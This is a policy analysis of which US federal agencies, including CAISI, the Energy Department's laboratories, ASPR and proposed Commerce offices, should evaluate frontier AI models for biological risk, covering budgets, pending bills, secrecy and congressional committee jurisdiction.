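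CAISI's regular budget has stayed at $10 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million. Britain's equivalent has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The think tank IFP argues that $15 million isn't enough for the tasks the administration gave CAISI in its AI Action Plan.

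At the Active Site trial's cost per participant, a biology laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling of beginners' success would cost about $6 million. Two such trials a year would exceed CAISI's regular budget, leaving nothing for tests of hacking or anything else.

More money wouldn't fully solve the hiring problem. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more at private companies, and suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty". That might work well for AI engineers, but people who expect to return to industry may hesitate to report that a future employer's model is dangerous, so Congress would need to set rules on which companies' models they could test.

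### What codifying CAISI would change

Representative Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would write CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee unanimously approved it in June. S. 3952, the Senate bill on AI standards, would also codify CAISI and expand the government's power to hire AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

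The main argument for permanently establishing CAISI in law is continuity. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Obernolte calls it "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency. Permanent status might also attract staff who don't want to join an office that could disappear.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in the text drafted just before the committee's vote, would place the centre in NIST. Its director would set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers, including classified evaluations of biological threats. The White House would have to include the director in its interagency work on AI policy, and the director could send findings directly to the National Security Council. The centre could hire up to 15 specialists outside normal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's.

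The bill would have given CAISI a place in the discussions last June, but not a vote. It rules out any power to regulate or enforce, and developers could still decline a test. The director would decide whether to publish results, but the bill doesn't protect the director from dismissal, so an administration could replace one who published an unwelcome result. The centre would expire after five years.

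The bill is also weak on biological expertise. It requires the director to consult departments and agencies including Energy, Defense, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, but it doesn't name the health department. The director may add other agencies and probably would, but naming ASPR and NIH in the text would be safer.

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, twice its regular budget. Obernolte thinks the eventual need is closer to $100 million, the figure in his June discussion draft. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal, saying nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources blame a House rule that barred the bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum, so the figure may well rise next year.

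### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Department of Energy can do the work on a large scale and in secret. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, which Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska introduced in 2024, based its case on the department's 17 national laboratories, their 40,000 or more scientists and engineers, and the National Nuclear Security Administration's classified computers.

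The bill would have set up a programme to evaluate and reduce AI risks. The department would have listed dangerous abilities, including helping to create biological threats, producing classified information and deceiving a human operator. But the programme was a small part of a plan for building AI. The bill authorised $2.4 billion a year, 240 times CAISI's regular budget, for five years. That money would also have covered datasets, computers, at least eight research centres and the training of 500 new researchers, and the bill set aside no particular sum for the risk work. It also gave the department no way to make a company hand over a model.

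The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal later also chose the Energy Department for S. 2938 and made participation mandatory, which the earlier bill had not done, as FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reports.

The laboratories could also check a model's advice through experiments with a harmless organism, which CAISI would have to arrange with others. Their equipment for this is improving. Pannu told Congress that Ginkgo Bioworks had won a $47 million federal contract to build a fully autonomous microbiology laboratory at the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest site. Such a laboratory could test many more AI-generated designs than a team of people could.

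NNSA also has relevant experience, having worked with Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 to test whether Claude would reveal nuclear weapons information and helped build a filter for dangerous questions. This is a good precedent for cooperation between a secretive agency and an AI company, but the method doesn't transfer easily to biology. The government owns the most important nuclear secrets and knows what they are. Most of the biology that could help an attacker is already in published papers, and the same facts may also help someone make a vaccine. Testers therefore have to judge how much a model adds to what is already public.

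Biological work would also have to compete for attention at the Department of Energy, whose security work is mainly nuclear, and S. 2938 doesn't mention biology. If Congress chooses the department, it should specify how much of the money is for biological work.

### The health and homeland security offices

ASPR knows the most about the effects of a biological attack and how the country could respond. It has a standing duty to assess threats to public health, and its staff buy vaccines, run the national stockpile and help write biosecurity policy. But it has no team that tests frontier models, and no law lets it require a developer to hand over a model. ASPR's health expertise would help it interpret test results, but it couldn't get those results without a developer's cooperation or another agency's help.

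ASPR's position has been insecure. In March 2025 the health department announced a plan to move it into the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In *American Biodefense*, a CSIS report, Friedrichs and colleagues (2026) urge Congress to retain ASPR and renew the pandemic preparedness law behind its main programmes. They also describe a proposed 35% cut to the part of ASPR that develops vaccines and treatments, and say that the administration had begun to make this and other cuts. If Congress gave ASPR a new AI duty without new money, the work would compete for funding with drugs and vaccines that protect people from outbreaks of every kind, including natural ones.

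The Homeland Security office wrote the department's 2024 report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, so it has the most direct experience with the kind of study the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would require. It can combine the department's intelligence with reports from local police and the FBI. The department already tells health officials which biological agents pose a material threat to the country, and the officials use those findings to decide which medicines to buy.

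Most of the office's everyday work does not involve assessing AI. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* lists 1,020 operations, exercises and training events in 2025, as well as BioWatch, a network that looks for biological agents in the air of 32 metropolitan areas. It lists no testing of AI models. Friedrichs and colleagues want the government to shut BioWatch down and replace it with a newer system under the CDC, so the office would lose its best-known biological programme.

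The office's future is also uncertain. Congress set it up in 2018 for five years and has since extended it, but the administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 proposed dividing its work among other parts of the department. According to *Peters Report Finds Trump Administration Has Dismantled Critical Counterterrorism Infrastructure*, from Senator Gary Peters' office, the department has removed more than 1,300 people from its counterterrorism work. Peters is the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the department, and his report is openly critical of Trump. The figure covers several parts of the department, so it doesn't show how many biologists or weapons analysts were removed.

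### Two proposed offices in Commerce

Some members of Congress would rather create a new body than expand an existing one. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules for developers and license independent verification organisations (IVOs). None of the existing candidate agencies has these powers.

The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. Romney's 2024 bill would have required Senate confirmation for the head of its review office. Confirmation can take months, but the delay seems worthwhile after what happened to Burns, because confirmation lets senators ask a nominee about biology before the job begins and makes a sudden replacement harder.

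The bill provides some outside scrutiny. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs and on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. Congress would also receive every emergency order. But the new office would have only 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering safety frameworks, IVO licensing and what counts as a major change to a model. It would need CAISI's engineers from the start and would compete with CAISI to hire more.

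The other proposal, from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, is for a single body in the Department of Commerce to promote safe and responsible biotechnology. Axios lists the body's main tasks as safety evaluations, standard practices and funding for research on building safety into biotechnology from the start. Friedrichs and colleagues support the idea and would add powers to monitor laboratories, investigate incidents and stop irresponsible research. They point out that no single federal body now oversees biological research laboratories.

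This body would be better able than any AI office to deal with the hypothetical start-up that grew a new organism with private money. It might also understand specialised biological models better than the Under Secretary, whose powers under the FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover most of them. But evaluating biotechnology differs from evaluating an AI model, and the published descriptions leave unclear whether the body could examine a model that exists only as software. If Congress created both offices without deciding this, each could reasonably assume that the other was responsible for a small model for designing viruses.

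### Promotion, secrecy and control

The US Department of Commerce would supervise an industry it also exists to help. Its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced CAISI's 2025 reorganisation, called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". An official with that mission may be reluctant to delay a major American model because of an ambiguous virology test.

Moving CAISI to the Energy Department to get it away from the Commerce Department's growth mission, as some lawmakers have suggested, might not help much, because Energy also promotes AI. Its laboratories take part in the Genesis Mission, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, and Transformer mentions a supercomputing agreement between the department and AI companies. Congress has separated promotion from regulation before. In 1974 it split the Atomic Energy Commission,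 which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation, and most of the rest eventually went to Energy.

The conflict matters less if the agency running the tests can't block a product's sale. NIST works closely with industry, and companies share information with it partly because it doesn't regulate them. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which a group of House members seeks more money for the agency, calls it a "trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards. The conflict becomes more dangerous when the same department also decides whether a company may sell its product, as the commerce secretary would under the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers.

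Secrecy keeps hazardous findings from attackers, but if a classified programme misses something or gives in to pressure, few people will know. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) asks the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible because other researchers and businesses use its findings. It mentions CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

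His argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. A company that reads about a software flaw can fix the product or stop using it, but few readers could protect themselves with a report on a chatbot's virology abilities. ABC News compares AI testing with the government's car crash tests, whose results officials publish so that buyers can choose safer cars. Unlike those results, a virology report might also help someone cause a pandemic.

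Testers could still publish a summary of their work, and GAO staff with security clearances could check the rest. H.R. 9363 would protect any information a developer shares and require the developer's consent before the director could make it public. A company could therefore block even a harmless summary that drew on information it had provided.

### Different agencies for different tasks

A threat assessment doesn't require access to an unreleased model, so CAISI has no special advantage in leading one. The intelligence agencies and Homeland Security know more about who might attack, and ASPR can estimate how many people would fall ill and whether hospitals could cope. However, Friedrichs and colleagues report that the office of the Director of National Intelligence no longer has a unit for biological threats, and they want Congress to restore it. The director, Jay Clayton, also leads Trump's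 Super Intelligence Force, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). He could order a threat assessment without a new law.

CAISI is the best place to start for model evaluation because it has the testers and the agreements. Energy's laboratories could handle the parts that need classified computers or experiments. The June discussion draft proposed something similar, a shared testbed run by Energy, NIST and the National Science Foundation. One agency would have to be in charge, though, or a developer could face two sets of testers with different questions and no agreed end date.

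CAISI as it is now is least suited to supervising auditors. A supervisor has to inspect what companies have done and punish those that broke the rules. H.R. 9363 would bar federal and state governments from regulating an activity using information about it that developers share with CAISI. If CAISI also licensed auditors, officials might learn from a voluntary test that an auditor had missed a serious biological risk, but be unable to use that knowledge against the developer. The June discussion draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST and made it responsible for both testing and supervising auditors. Giving supervision to a separate Under Secretary would avoid part of the problem, but the two offices would still need a rule about when a tester may warn the supervisor.

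No federal agency supervises the auditors that AI companies are hiring under the September accord. iDNES.cz reports that the companies expect the committees that will judge their compliance with the accord to meet by 31 January. These committees will oversee the companies' own safety teams and need not include a biologist.

### Committees have their own candidates

Members of Congress often assign work to an agency that their own committee oversees. Markey and Budd, who chose ASPR in 2023, both sat on the Senate health committee. Manchin chaired the Senate energy committee when he proposed the Department of Energy AI Act. Obernolte sits on the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST. Their choices may still have been good, and a committee's members and staff know the agencies they deal with. But a bill's sponsors do not always choose an agency by comparing the candidates.

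The choice of agency also affects a bill's chances, because it helps determine which committees consider the bill. A bill confined to NIST can go through House Science and Senate Commerce, as the attempts to codify CAISI have. An ASPR bill would normally go to House Energy and Commerce and the Senate health committee, and a Homeland Security bill to the two homeland security committees. An NNSA bill would involve the armed services committees, whose members are used to classified programmes but have less experience of regulating companies.

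The proposals for the Commerce Department overlap most in the Senate, where both H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act would send reports to the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's likely next head, is also a lead sponsor of the Senate bill to codify CAISI. In the House, reports on CAISI would go to the Science Committee and reports on the IVO market to Energy and Commerce. Unless the two House committees worked together, the Science Committee could learn that CAISI had found a model dangerous while Energy and Commerce learned that an auditor had approved the same model.

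Dividing the tasks among the agencies best suited to them would involve still more committees, and the money would come from several appropriations bills. Congress could pass the whole plan but fund only the Commerce supervisor and not the Energy laboratories. The supervisor would then have the power to restrict a model but too few biologists to judge whether it was dangerous. A single lead agency with authority to pay the others for their work would reduce that risk. CAISI could take this role, but it would need a budget of more than $10 million a year.
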